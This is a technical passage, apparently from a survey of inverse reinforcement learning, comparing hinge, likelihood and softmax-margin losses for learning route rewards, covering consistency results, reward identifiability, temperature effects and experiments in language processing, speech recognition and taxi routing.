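The likelihood always ranks by popularity, which gives the correct ranking for the commuting routes but not for the streets. Softmax-margin ranks the streets correctly once the temperature $T$ is below about 0.84, but lowering $T$ also increases the error on the commuting routes.

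Nowak-Vila and colleagues explain why the hinge succeeds in one example and fails in the other. They prove that it is consistent whenever the cost is a distance along a tree, and parallel streets form the simplest tree, a line. They also prove a necessary condition for problems with more than two outputs. The cost must be a distance, and for any three outputs there must be an output $z$, possibly one of the three, that lies between each pair:

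$$\Delta(y_1,y_2)=\Delta(y_1,z)+\Delta(z,y_2),$$

and likewise for the other two pairs. On the streets, the middle one serves as $z$. The commuting routes have no such $z$, because the distances are 2, 5 and 5. A uniform cost fails for the same reason. Whether the necessary condition is also sufficient remains open.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that the hinge loss is consistent when the cost is a distance and one output has at least half the probability. This extends a result for uniform costs that they credit to Yufeng Liu.

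At a positive temperature, a softmax-margin model can still be useful when it ranks the routes wrongly, because an analyst can recover the drivers' choice frequencies from its rewards and pick the route with the lowest expected cost. The frequencies $p$ satisfy the condition that led to the minimiser formula, $p_j=\sum_ip_i\,q_i(j)$, which holds for any cost. For given rewards, this condition has exactly one solution because every $q_i(j)$ is positive. The solution is the long-run distribution of a process that moves from route $i$ to route $j$ with probability $q_i(j)$. With the likelihood, the predicted probabilities are already the choice frequencies.

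The hinge loss doesn't allow this. For the commuting routes, it sets C's reward 3 below those of A and B whenever no route has a majority. It therefore gives the same rewards when the A/B/C split is 26/26/48 as when it is 40/40/20, although C is the best prediction in the first case and the worst in the second.

Mao and colleagues also prove that a broad class of losses with a hard maximum over wrong outputs is inconsistent, including both the additive and the multiplicative structured hinge. In their proof, half the demonstrations show one output and half show another. Giving every output the same score then minimises the loss, and the tie-breaking rule selects an output that appears in no demonstration. The class includes a loss labelled "Conditional Random Field", but this loss takes a maximum over pairwise logistic losses. The ordinary likelihood sums over all outputs, so it is outside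 the class, and it remains consistent for a uniform cost.

### Long paths

A single whole route rarely accounts for a majority of trips. If drivers take the more popular turn 90% of the time, independently at each fork, the most common route accounts for 53% of trips after six forks, 48% after seven, and about half a percent after fifty.

With a cost of 1 for any wrong route, maximum margin planning then learns nothing from long trips, even though drivers agree on each turn nine times out of ten. If every trip passes at least seven such forks, equal rewards minimise the expected hinge loss in every situation. Zero weights give equal rewards whatever the features are, so any penalty on the weights leads to the zero reward.

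A cost that counts wrong turns can avoid the problem. Suppose a driver meets the same forks whichever way they turned before, as when each detour rejoins the main route before the next fork, and suppose reward and cost both add up over forks. The best route then combines the best turn at each fork, so the maximum over routes splits into a sum:

$$\max_y\sum_m\big[r_m(y_m)+c\,\mathbf 1(y_m\ne y^*_m)\big]-\sum_m r_m(y^*_m)=\sum_m\Big(\max_{a}\big[r_m(a)+c\,\mathbf 1(a\ne y^*_m)\big]-r_m(y^*_m)\Big).$$

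Here $r_m(a)$ is the reward for turn $a$ at fork $m$, and $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the turns differ and 0 otherwise. Each term on the right is a separate hinge loss. At a two-way fork, the more popular turn gets a reward $c$ higher than the other turn, whether 51% or 99% of the demonstrations take it.

The same 40/30/30 split can therefore give a different result. Suppose 40% of drivers go left at two successive forks, 30% go right only at the first, and 30% go right only at the second. No route has a majority, but 70% of drivers go left at each fork, so the hinge loss selects the most common route. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove consistency for two such forks without requiring the reward of the whole route to be a sum.

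Combining the most popular turn at each fork does not always give the most popular route. Suppose 40% of drivers turn right at all three forks, 33% turn left at all three, and 9% take each of the three routes with exactly one right turn. At each fork, 51% of drivers turn left, so the hinge selects the all-left route. This is correct if the cost counts wrong turns, but not if the goal is to find the most common route.

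The difficulty returns at three-way forks. If drivers split 40/30/30 at each fork, each term of the sum is smallest when the three turns have equal rewards, so counting mistakes per step gives the popular turn no lead anywhere on the route. Softmax-margin also splits into one term per fork, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, but it gives the popular turn a lead at every fork, of 0.404 at $T=1$ and 0.069 at $T=0.1$.

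On most road networks, a turn changes which junctions the driver reaches next, so the loss does not split into a separate term for each junction. Counting the segments that differ therefore gives no general guarantee, as the commuting routes show.

### Repairs

The robust loss of Bashiri and colleagues, which uses the cost to define its entropy, avoids these failures. Nowak-Vila and colleagues call the same function the Max-Min-Margin loss and note that it is consistent for every cost. On the 40/30/30 split with a uniform cost, it gives A a lead of 1. This difference may explain why the robust method did better on the noisy highway demonstrations, although that experiment did not isolate its effect.

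Nowak-Vila and colleagues also propose a loss closer to the hinge, called Restricted-Max-Margin. The hinge loss takes its maximum over all distributions of routes, while Restricted-Max-Margin allows only those for which the demonstrated route would be the best prediction. It equals half the hinge loss when there are two routes, and it is consistent for a uniform cost however many routes there are. It is inconsistent for some other costs, and they leave open whether the restricted maximum can be computed efficiently on structured problems.

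*Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007) proposed either adding bounds to the optimisation or truncating the hinge. Truncation caps the loss on any single example but makes the loss function non-convex.

Mao and colleagues start from the likelihood instead. Their structured logistic loss sums the log-likelihood loss over every possible output, weighting each by its similarity to the demonstration:

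$$-\sum_{y}\big(1-\Delta(y,y^*)\big)\log P(y\mid w),$$

with the cost scaled to be at most 1. At the minimum, each route's probability is proportional to its expected similarity to the drivers' routes, so the ranking follows expected cost. In the two earlier examples it puts the best prediction first, with leads of 0.182 for the middle street and 0.143 for route C.

Besides consistency, they prove that if training brings the loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the expected cost is within $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ of its own minimum, provided the model can represent the best scores. Getting within 0.02 of the minimum cost could therefore require getting within 0.0001 of the minimum loss. Another of their losses, built from hinges, tightens the bound on cost to $\varepsilon$ but is not differentiable everywhere.

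Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, obtain the stronger kind of bound with smooth losses. For two options, their loss is a straight line for leads between −1 and 1 and continues as a smooth curve on either side. With a logistic curve, the minimising lead is

$$s=1+\log\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\text{for } p>\tfrac12.$$

The 70/30 split gives a lead of 1.847 and the 99/1 split gives 5.595. Like the hinge, the loss jumps to a lead of 1 once an option has a majority, but the rest of the lead grows with the size of the majority. The construction extends to structured outputs by summing over alternatives instead of taking a maximum. Because the loss is smooth, its gradients can be estimated from random samples, which made training 23 times faster than a structured support vector machine on a sequence-labelling task with many possible labels.

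An analyst can also keep the hinge loss and replace several noisy labels for the same input with their majority vote. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025) shows that this makes the structured hinge loss consistent as the number of labels per vote grows. On the 40/30/30 split, with ties broken at random, A wins 49.8% of votes taken over ten trips and 50.4% of those taken over eleven, so eleven trips per vote are enough for the hinge to select A.

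For structured outputs, Cheng and Duchi's guarantee requires the number of labels to grow with the logarithm of the number of outputs. Few trips in a GPS record share both endpoints, so an analyst would often have to pool similar trips. Voting also discards how often each route was chosen, which matters if the model has to predict how traffic will divide.

### When the reward has few features

These results mostly assume that every route's reward can vary freely. In IRL, all trips share one weight vector, and this can change which loss does better.

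Shared weights can help the hinge loss learn to predict the most popular route even where no route has a majority. Suppose the same feature distinguishes the popular route everywhere, and let $m\le1$ be the score lead it produces. In a two-way choice that splits 90/10, the expected hinge loss is $1-0.8m$. In a three-way choice that splits 40/30/30, it is $1+0.2m$. If more than a fifth of trips involve the 90/10 choice, the total loss falls as $m$ grows, and training sets $m=1$. The model then predicts the popular route in the three-way choice too, whereas training on those trips alone would have produced a tie.

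A restricted reward can also make the likelihood perform worse than the hinge. In the next example, the reward has one weight for avoiding a toll and another for the share of the route on main roads. The three situations are equally common, and the third column shows the difference in features between the popular option and its alternative.

| Popular option | Share of drivers | Feature difference | Lead, likelihood | Lead, hinge |
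|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll-free road over a similar toll road | 55% | (1, 0) | −0.17 | 1 |
| Main road with a toll over free back streets | 99% | (−1, 1) | 2.18 | 1 |
| Half main road over back streets, both free | 55% | (0, 0.5) | 1.01 | 1 |

The hinge loss gives $w=(1,\,2)$, which predicts the popular option every time. The likelihood at $T=1$ gives $w=(-0.17,\,2.02)$, which predicts the toll road in the first situation, where most drivers avoid it. No weights can reproduce all three shares, and maximizing the likelihood reverses the slight preference in the first situation to better fit the near-unanimous choice in the second. Changing the temperature only rescales the likelihood's weights. The hinge loss avoids this conflict because the lead that minimizes it is the same for a 55% majority as for a 99% one.

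This example favours the hinge, but others do not. Cheng and Duchi prove that with linear scores and two classes, for every non-negative convex loss of the lead, there are data on which training finds a linear predictor nearly at right angles to a perfectly good one. They show that voting over enough labels fixes this too, if the loss is consistent for unrestricted scores and the predictor class contains an optimal predictor.

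The hinge has better guarantees when some reward in the class explains the demonstrations perfectly. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) finds no useful general bound for multiclass losses that combine a maximum with a convex hinge, but proves bounds under a similar assumption. *Consistency vs. Realizable H-Consistency* (2013) draws the same distinction in comparing the multiclass hinge with a logistic loss that scores each class separately. The assumption holds for separable demonstrations but not for those of the drivers in these examples.

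If more than half the demonstrations take the same route, someone who only needs the best route may prefer the hinge loss, even with freely adjustable rewards. When demonstrations split 51/49 between two routes, giving both routes equal reward puts the hinge loss 0.02 above its minimum, but the likelihood loss only 0.0002 above its own. Training the hinge loss to within 0.001 of its minimum therefore guarantees that the learned rewards rank the popular route first, while rewards trained equally close to the likelihood minimum may still rank the other route first.

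## What the size of a learned reward means

The rewards learned with these losses often rank the same route first, but the gap in reward between it and the other routes varies widely. Whether any of those gaps describes the drivers depends on what we can infer from their choices, which depends on how we assume they choose.

### One state and two actions

Suppose a driver faces a one-step choice between actions $a$ and $b$, and let $m$ be the reward of $a$ minus the reward of $b$. If the driver is optimal and always takes $a$, the analyst learns only that $m\ge0$. In longer problems, too, an optimal demonstrator reveals only that the demonstrated behaviour earns at least as much as any alternative. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if each state has a unique best action, one can explain the data by giving that action any positive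 reward and every other action zero.

A soft-optimal driver at temperature $T$ takes $a$ with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, so

$$m=T\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The exact values of $p$ and $T$ therefore determine $m$ exactly at any positive temperature, however low. Over many steps, the same calculation gives differences in action values, since $\log[\pi(a\mid s)/\pi(b\mid s)]$ equals $[Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)]/T$. If $T$ is unknown, the choices determine these differences only up to scale.

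If the true lead stays at 1 while the temperature falls, the exact $p$ gives $m=1$ at every positive $T$. At $T=0$ the driver always takes $a$, which fits every positive lead, so the set of compatible leads jumps from a single number to the half-line $m>0$.

The jump disappears if the analyst knows $p$ only approximately. If $p$ is known to within 0.01, the compatible leads run from 0.95 to 1.05 at $T=1$. At $T=0.1$ they include everything above 0.46, and at $T=0.01$ everything above 0.046. The last two ranges have no upper limit because $p=1$ is within the margin of error. The lower limit goes to zero with $T$, so in the limit the analyst learns only the inequality that a perfectly optimal driver's choices would reveal.

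Finite samples create this kind of error. With $n$ observed choices, the standard error of the estimated lead is about $T/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. The table shows how many choices it takes to reduce it to 0.1 when the true lead is 1.

| Temperature | Probability of $b$ | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.450 | 10,100 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 509 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 238 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 602 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

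The number is smallest near $T=0.42$, where the driver takes the worse action about one time in twelve. At higher temperatures noise obscures the preference, and at lower ones the driver makes too few mistakes to show how strong the preference is. The formula is only rough in the last row, because a sample of 22,000 choices contains one $b$ on average. With probability 37% it contains none, and the unregularised estimate is then infinite.

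### Changes that leave behaviour the same

With more than one state, even an exactly known policy leaves part of the reward undetermined. Let $\gamma<1$ be the discount factor and $\pi$ a policy that gives every action a positive probability. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards that make $\pi$ soft-optimal are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a)=T\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

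where $v$ is any function of the state. Whichever $v$ the analyst picks turns out to be the value function for that reward. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions the reward has $|S||A|$ entries, and the policy supplies only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves $|S|$ free numbers, one for each state.

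The terms in $v$ are potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also change freely on events of probability zero. The temperature multiplies only the first term, so the undetermined part is the same at every positive $T$. If we hold $\pi$ fixed and lower the assumed temperature toward zero, the first term vanishes and only shaped versions of the zero reward remain. This is because a nearly hard planner who still mixes between actions must be nearly indifferent between them.

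Shaping is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose a left turn leads to a bridge and a right turn to a tunnel, and the driver values the bridge crossing at 1 and everything else at 0. A shaped reward that gives the 1 to the left turn rather than the bridge crossing predicts the same choices. If a new road layout swaps the two destinations, the true reward favours turning right, but the shaped reward still favours turning left.

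Observing the driver in both layouts settles the matter. The lead of left over right is 1 in the first layout and −1 in the second. Half the sum of these leads is the difference in reward between the turns, 0, and half their difference is the bridge's advantage over the tunnel, 1. Cao and colleagues prove in general that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. (The constant is harmless because their agents never stop acting. On a road network, where trips end on arrival, a constant per segment affects the choice between long and short routes.)

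Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a checkable condition for "sufficiently different". They write the two unknown value functions as the solution of a linear system. The reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank $2|S|-1$, one less than the number of unknowns. This matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors. Temperature multiplies differences in log-probabilities on the other side of the equations, so it affects the size of the recovered reward but not whether recovery is possible.

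They also show that some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many demonstrators the analyst observes. If the state includes something that actions don't affect, such as the weather, a bonus for sunny days doesn't change anyone's choices. Restricting the reward to a few features can remove such ambiguities. If the features cannot express a constant reward and a similar rank condition holds, the constant is determined too.

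The remaining ambiguity matters for some uses of the reward and not for others. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare which rewards would produce the same data with which rewards give the same result in an application. The data suffice for the application if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result.

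Rewards that depend on what happens next are also ambiguous when outcomes are random. If a drawbridge is open to traffic half the time, a reward of 2 for finding it open and −2 for finding it raised has the same average as a reward of zero for both. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change $S'$-redistribution. It does not affect a driver's behaviour under the present timetable, but if the bridge starts opening to traffic more often, the two rewards lead to different predicted behaviour.

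### How fast the error falls

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the error from $n$ demonstrations for rewards with $d$ features, using the min-max loss. In the simplest case, transitions are deterministic and some weights $w^*$ reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. For large enough $n$, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, the learned weights $\hat w$ satisfy

$$(\hat w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(\hat w-w^*)\ \lesssim\ \frac{Td}{n},\qquad \mathrm{KL}\ \lesssim\ \frac dn.$$

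$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $w^*$, and KL is the divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over paths and the learned one. Earlier bounds on the expected loss shrank like $1/\sqrt n$, so making the bound ten times smaller took a hundred times as many demonstrations, whereas at the new rate it takes ten times as many. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on $Td/n$ by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

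Temperature affects the bound through $H$ as well as the factor $T$, so a low temperature does not necessarily make the reward easier to learn. In the two-action state, $H$ is $p(1-p)/T$. Dividing $T/n$ by this gives a squared error of $T^2/(n\,p(1-p))$, the formula used for the table. At low temperature the loss is almost flat around the true lead, and a large error in the reward counts for little in the bound because it hardly affects behaviour. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of demonstrations, which in this example is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, or about 22,000 at $T=0.1$ before constants. A second version of the theorem has no minimum, but its constants grow as $T$ falls.

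Temperature cancels from the leading term of the KL bound. Predicted behaviour can therefore be accurate long before the size of the reward is.

When actions have random outcomes, the luck in those outcomes adds a term to $Td$, and this term need not shrink as $T$ does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that using the action likelihood would avoid this term but make the loss non-convex.

The fast rate also holds for learning from several environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose where the next demonstration takes place. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments, then picks the one expected to add the most information. If transitions are deterministic, the reward lost in the worst environment is at most of order $Td^2/N$, up to logarithmic factors, where $N$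 is the number of demonstrations and $d$ the number of identifiable directions. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase.

Low temperatures lengthen that phase. The powers of $T$ in its bound cancel, but the bound is still inversely proportional to the probability of the demonstrator's least likely choice, which shrinks as $T$ falls. Villin and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover deterministic demonstrators. For an environment outside the available set, the bound has another term for features of the reward that can't be learned from any of the available environments, and more demonstrations don't reduce that term.

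In experiments at $T=0.05$ with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes whose goals were walled off. A soft-optimal demonstrator wanders evenly in such a maze, which shows that the reachable squares all have the same reward. A hard planner would be indifferent there, so its path would depend on how it breaks ties.

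### Where the units come from

A likelihood method measures reward in units of the assumed noise. At a temperature of $T=1$, a weight of 2 on avoiding tolls means that avoiding a toll multiplies the odds of choosing a route by $e^2$, about 7.4. At an assumed temperature of 10, the same choices would give a weight of 20.

A margin method learns a reward in the units of the cost function. For the three commuting routes, the hinge loss gave $w=(1,\,3)$, matching costs of one and three segments. If the costs are measured in metres instead, with 200 metres to a segment, the weights become $(200,\,600)$ when the regulariser is weak enough, even though the driver's behaviour is the same.

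These units cancel in a ratio of weights. For example, the weight on a toll divided by the weight on a minute of travel is the number of minutes the toll is worth. This ratio doesn't depend on the assumed temperature under an unregularised likelihood, but under the hinge loss it can still depend on the relative penalties for different mistakes, as it does in the commuting example.

To forecast how traffic will divide, an analyst needs $w/T$, which maximum-likelihood training estimates. Hinge-loss training gives a reward without a temperature, so to get probabilities from it the analyst has to fit a temperature separately to the observed frequencies.

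### When the assumed temperature is wrong

Suppose drivers have temperature $T_0$ and the analyst assumes $T$. By the scaling identity, the learned reward tends to $T/T_0$ times the true one. With a true lead of 1, $T_0=0.5$ and $T=1$, the analyst learns a lead of 2. Predictions in the same setting are still right, and a hard planner still makes the same choices.

The error matters when the learned reward is combined with a number from another source. Suppose the better route leads by 1 in true reward but by 2 in learned reward. If the city adds a penalty of 1.5 to that route, it falls behind in true reward but still ranks first under the learned reward.

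Villin and colleagues bound the loss when an agent plans with the rescaled reward at the assumed temperature. The loss, measured in reward plus $T$ times entropy, grows with the square of $T/T_0-1$. In the two-action state with a true lead of 1 and an assumed temperature of 1, the agent loses about 0.001 if the reward is 10% too large and 0.067 if it is twice its true size. Small errors in the assumed temperature therefore cause little loss, but more demonstrations do not remove it.

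Misjudging the temperature causes more harm when demonstrators have different temperatures. Suppose tolls and hills both have a true weight of 1, but one driver, with temperature 0.5, demonstrates only choices about tolls, and another, with temperature 2, demonstrates only choices about hills. An analyst who assumes $T=1$ for both drivers learns a weight of 2 for tolls and 0.5 for hills. Tolls then appear to matter four times as much as hills, so even a hard planner can choose wrongly.

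*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does not use a temperature. Instead, for each demonstrator $k$, the analyst specifies a number $\varepsilon_k$ and keeps only the rewards under which that demonstrator's expected reward is within $\varepsilon_k$ of the best possible. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to one, which fixes their scale.

If a driver takes $a$ 90% of the time with a declared shortfall of 0.05, the lead of $a$ must lie between −0.056 and 0.5. With a larger lead, the 10% of mistakes would produce a shortfall above 0.05. A second driver who always takes $a$, with a declared shortfall of 0.01, raises the lower limit to −0.01. Additional demonstrators can only narrow this range.

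The paper proves that, under any reward left in the set, truly optimal behaviour falls short by at most

$$\|\mu-\mu^*\|_1+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu^*$ is the optimal behaviour's normalised visit counts, and $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are averages of the demonstrators' counts and shortfalls, with whatever weights make the bound smallest. Another theorem needs no nearly optimal demonstrator, provided that the demonstrators between them rule out every badly wrong reward. Temperature appears in neither bound. By contrast, maximum entropy IRL with a preset temperature for each demonstrator can keep an error above a fixed constant on data for which this bound is as small as one likes.

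The declared shortfall poses a similar problem to the temperature, because it is measured in units of reward. If the true lead is 0.8, the first driver's shortfall is 0.08, and declaring 0.05 excludes the true reward. Declaring too large a shortfall keeps the true reward in the set, but the set is larger and the analyst still has to choose from it.

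## Experiments between the hinge and the likelihood

Many of the differences described so far depend on whether the demonstrations are separable, how often one route has a majority, and how many features the reward has. To find out how much the loss matters in practice, researchers have trained the same model with different losses on the same task and features.

The hinge and the likelihood differ in both temperature and cost weight, so comparing only these two can't show which setting causes a difference in accuracy. Softmax-margin helps separate the effects of the two settings because it combines the likelihood's temperature with the hinge's cost term. Researchers in language processing included it in their comparisons from 2010 onwards, but the comparisons on driving routes below, from 2008 and 2023, left it out.

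### Names in news articles

Gimpel and Smith compared seven training methods on named-entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in a text. They used English news articles from a 2003 competition and a model with about 1.3 million features that labels each word of a sentence. Their cost function is the number of wrongly labelled words. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked names that are correct) and recall (the share of actual names that the model marks).

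They tuned each method on development data and scored it on separate test data. The table gives five of the seven methods, with the cost weight that did best on the development data.

| Method | $T$ | $c$ | Development F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0 | 0 | 90.48 | 83.98 |
| Likelihood | 1 | 0 | 90.79 | 85.46 |
| Hinge, subgradient steps | 0 | 1 | 91.17 | 85.28 |
| Hinge, MIRA | 0 | 20 | 91.13 | 85.72 |
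| Softmax-margin | 1 | 5 | 91.30 | 85.84 |

MIRA, the margin infused relaxed algorithm, makes the smallest change to the weights that gives the required margin on the current sentence. The remaining two methods minimise the expected cost and the Jensen risk bound, and scored 85.59 and 85.65 respectively on the test data.

In a paired bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the test data, softmax-margin was significantly better than the likelihood, the perceptron and the subgradient hinge ($p<0.03$). Its lead over MIRA and the two risk-based methods was not significant. The subgradient hinge scored 0.38 higher than the likelihood on the development data but 0.18 lower on the test data, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer either.

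The two hinge rows differ by 0.44 points on the test data, more than the 0.38 between softmax-margin and the likelihood. The optimiser may explain much of this difference, since MIRA sets its own step sizes while the subgradient method used a fixed step of 0.01. But the two runs also used different cost weights, which may account for some of it.

The tuning was also uneven. Gimpel and Smith tried three regularisation strengths and four cost weights, with and without averaging the model weights over training. This gave softmax-margin 24 combinations but the likelihood only six, because it has no cost weight. For the hinge, the scaling identity makes some combinations redundant, since only the product of cost weight and regularisation strength matters at $T=0$. The best subgradient run used the smallest value of each, which is the weakest effective regularisation on the grid, so an even weaker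 setting might have done better.

### A sweep of temperature and cost weight

Martins and colleagues used the same news data and the same number of features, but trained with an online algorithm that works for every loss in the family. They also tested dependency parsing, which links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. The parsing score is the percentage of words, excluding punctuation, that the parser links to the correct parent. Here are their results for English, with their settings converted to $T$ and $c$:

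| $T$ | $c$ | $c/T$ | Named entities, F1 | Parsing, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 85.48 | 90.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 85.54 | 90.95 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 85.65 | 91.04 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 85.72 | 91.01 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 85.55 | 90.94 |
| 1/5 | 1 | 5 | 85.48 | 90.91 |
| 0 | 1 | ∞ | 85.41 | 90.75 |

The likelihood in the first row and the hinge in the last score almost the same, differing by 0.07 on names and 0.01 on parsing. The best settings on both tasks lie between them and beat the likelihood by 0.24 on names and 0.28 on parsing. On names, F1 was still rising at $c=5$, the largest cost weight in the sweep, so a larger weight may do better.

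On names, the runs with $T=1$, $c=5$ and with $T=1/5$, $c=1$ have the same $c/T$ and used the same $\lambda$, so by the scaling identity they differ only in effective regularisation, by a factor of five. Their scores differ by 0.24, the same amount by which the best setting improves on the likelihood. In parsing, the corresponding difference is 0.10. A reader who compares temperatures without adjusting for the change in regularisation would attribute its effect to temperature.

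The optimiser also affects the score. With the same likelihood loss and regularisation, L-BFGS, a standard batch method, reached an F1 of 85.31, compared with 85.48 for the online algorithm. Martins and colleagues give no significance test for the sweep, and picking the best row after seeing the test scores tends to exaggerate its lead.

In both named-entity recognition experiments, softmax-margin performed best, followed by the likelihood and then the hinge (apart from MIRA). But the experiments share data, features and two authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Other tests in 2010 on multiclass problems, sequences and multiple-instance learning also found that mixing entropy with a margin could improve accuracy.

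### Adding a cost to the likelihood

Other experiments kept the temperature at 1 and changed only the cost. They isolate one of the two steps that lead to the hinge loss, but they don't test the hinge loss.

In *Training a Log-Linear Parser with Loss Functions via Softmax-Margin*, Auli and Lopez (2011) trained a parser for combinatory categorial grammar, which gives each word a detailed grammatical category and combines neighbouring categories into a parse. They trained it on 39,603 sentences and tested it on 2,407, measuring F1 over the labelled links between words. Before parsing, a separate program restricts each word to a few likely categories. Allowing fewer categories speeds up parsing but leaves the parser fewer alternatives to consider.

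| Training loss | Narrow search | Wide search |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 87.73 | 87.65 |
| Softmax-margin, cost for wrong links | 88.10 | 88.51 |
| Softmax-margin, cost for missed links | 87.66 | 87.77 |
| Softmax-margin, cost for both | 88.09 | 88.58 |

The wider search did not help the model trained by likelihood, but it raised the best softmax-margin score by 0.49. This fits the purpose of the cost, which trains the model to score bad parses well below the correct one. That separation matters more when the search includes more bad parses.

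The choice of cost function also matters. Penalising only missed links gained little, and with the narrow search it scored slightly below the likelihood. When Auli and Lopez later added a better model of word categories, the likelihood version improved to 88.86 and the best cost-trained version to 89.25. This gain of 0.39 was less than half the gain in the weaker system.

Auli and Lopez also tested whether an exact cost is worth its price. F1 itself doesn't add up over the parts of a parse, so they made the dynamic program count correct links and total links, as a route planner could do for intersection over union. Each part of a sentence then needed 44 entries on average, and training took about ten times as long. In the smaller experiment where this was feasible, the exact cost scored 87.71, the simple sum of wrong and missed links scored 87.69, and the likelihood scored 87.46. The simple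 sum thus gave nearly all the benefit at the ordinary cost of training. (The printed recursion multiplies each parse's weight by the cost, but softmax-margin requires the exponential of the cost.)

Saon and Povey measured the effect of the cost in speech recognition, using 50 hours of English broadcast news. Without the cost, the loss is MMI, the speech field's version of the likelihood. Adding a cost of 0.2 for each wrongly labelled slice of sound reduced the word error rate from 22.2% to 21.2% on one test set and from 25.3% to 24.2% on another. Minimum phone error, a criterion based on expected errors, came in between, at 21.9% and 24.7%.

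Cost weights from 0.1 to 0.3 worked about equally well, and the same range was best for an Arabic system trained on 1,400 hours, so the weight needs little tuning in this application. In the earlier paper on boosted MMI, Povey and colleagues had also found improvements over minimum phone error, though not consistently. MMI, boosted MMI and two criteria based on expected errors differed little in a later test with deep neural networks on 300 hours of telephone speech.

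Neural models of language also used the cost term. In *Syntactic Scaffolds for Semantic Structures*, Swayamdipta, Thomson and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find which phrases in a sentence describe who did what to whom. They chose softmax-margin after finding in early experiments that including a cost helped, and they set the cost to 1 for each predicted phrase missing from the correct answer.

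### Lowering the temperature with the cost in place

Lowering the temperature of softmax-margin to zero while keeping its cost function gives the hinge loss. Kummerfeld, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein (2015), in *An Empirical Analysis of Optimization for Max-Margin NLP*, compared training methods on existing systems for recognising names, linking mentions of the same person or thing, parsing and summarising. They concluded that margin methods equal or beat likelihood methods on almost all these tasks.

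In many of the systems, however, the "likelihood" method was softmax-margin, so the comparison is mainly between $T=1$ and $T=0$ with the cost present in both. It gives little evidence about the plain likelihood. It also favoured the margin methods, because Kummerfeld and colleagues tuned those for each task but ran the likelihood methods with each system's default settings. They reported scores on the same development data they used for tuning.

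The exception was linking mentions, where the margin methods did not match the likelihood. The model for this task sums over hidden links between mentions, which a likelihood may handle better. Its developers had already tuned its cost function for softmax-margin.

This result seems to conflict with Gimpel and Smith's, in which the hinge performed worse than softmax-margin. The optimisers may explain part of the disagreement. Kummerfeld and colleagues recommend combining online subgradient steps, a method from Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, with AdaGrad. AdaGrad gives each weight its own step size and reduces it as gradients accumulate. Shrinking steps suit the hinge, but Gimpel and Smith used a fixed step size.

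Kummerfeld and colleagues also tried two cutting-plane methods on the same hinge objective, and both needed more passes through the data to reach their best accuracy. On the name task, the batch version took about 61 times as long per pass as the perceptron, while the subgradient method took 3.9 times as long. The batch version's accuracy also fluctuated so much during training that it was difficult to choose settings. In theory all these methods approach the same minimum, but researchers usually stop training long before reaching it.

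### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

The 2008 paper that introduced maximum entropy IRL also compared it with maximum margin planning. After discarding poor GPS traces, Ziebart and colleagues trained on a fifth of the taxi trips and tested on the other 7,403. Each model predicted the route between a known origin and destination, using the same 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns.

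| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Noisy turns, then the best path | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum entropy IRL beats the margin method by 3.5 points on distance and 6.4 points on matched trips. Both gaps are statistically significant and much larger than any in the language experiments, except the perceptron's.

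The model in the third row, which Bayesian IRL uses, already closes about two thirds of the gap between maximum margin planning and maximum entropy IRL.

The experiment changed more than the loss. To save time and avoid cycles, Ziebart and colleagues trained the maximum entropy model to distinguish the driver's route from a fixed set of reasonably good routes rather than from all possible ones. Their description of the experiment doesn't give the margin method's cost function or say how they tuned it, so a poorly chosen cost function could explain some of the gap.

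### Receding horizon inverse planning

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* repeated the comparison on a far larger scale and added an intermediate method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), which uses soft planning for the next $H$ steps and follows the best path after that.

Starting from the hard values $V_0$, the algorithm applies $H$ soft backups to obtain $V_1,\dots,V_H$. The last backup defines the probability of each turn,

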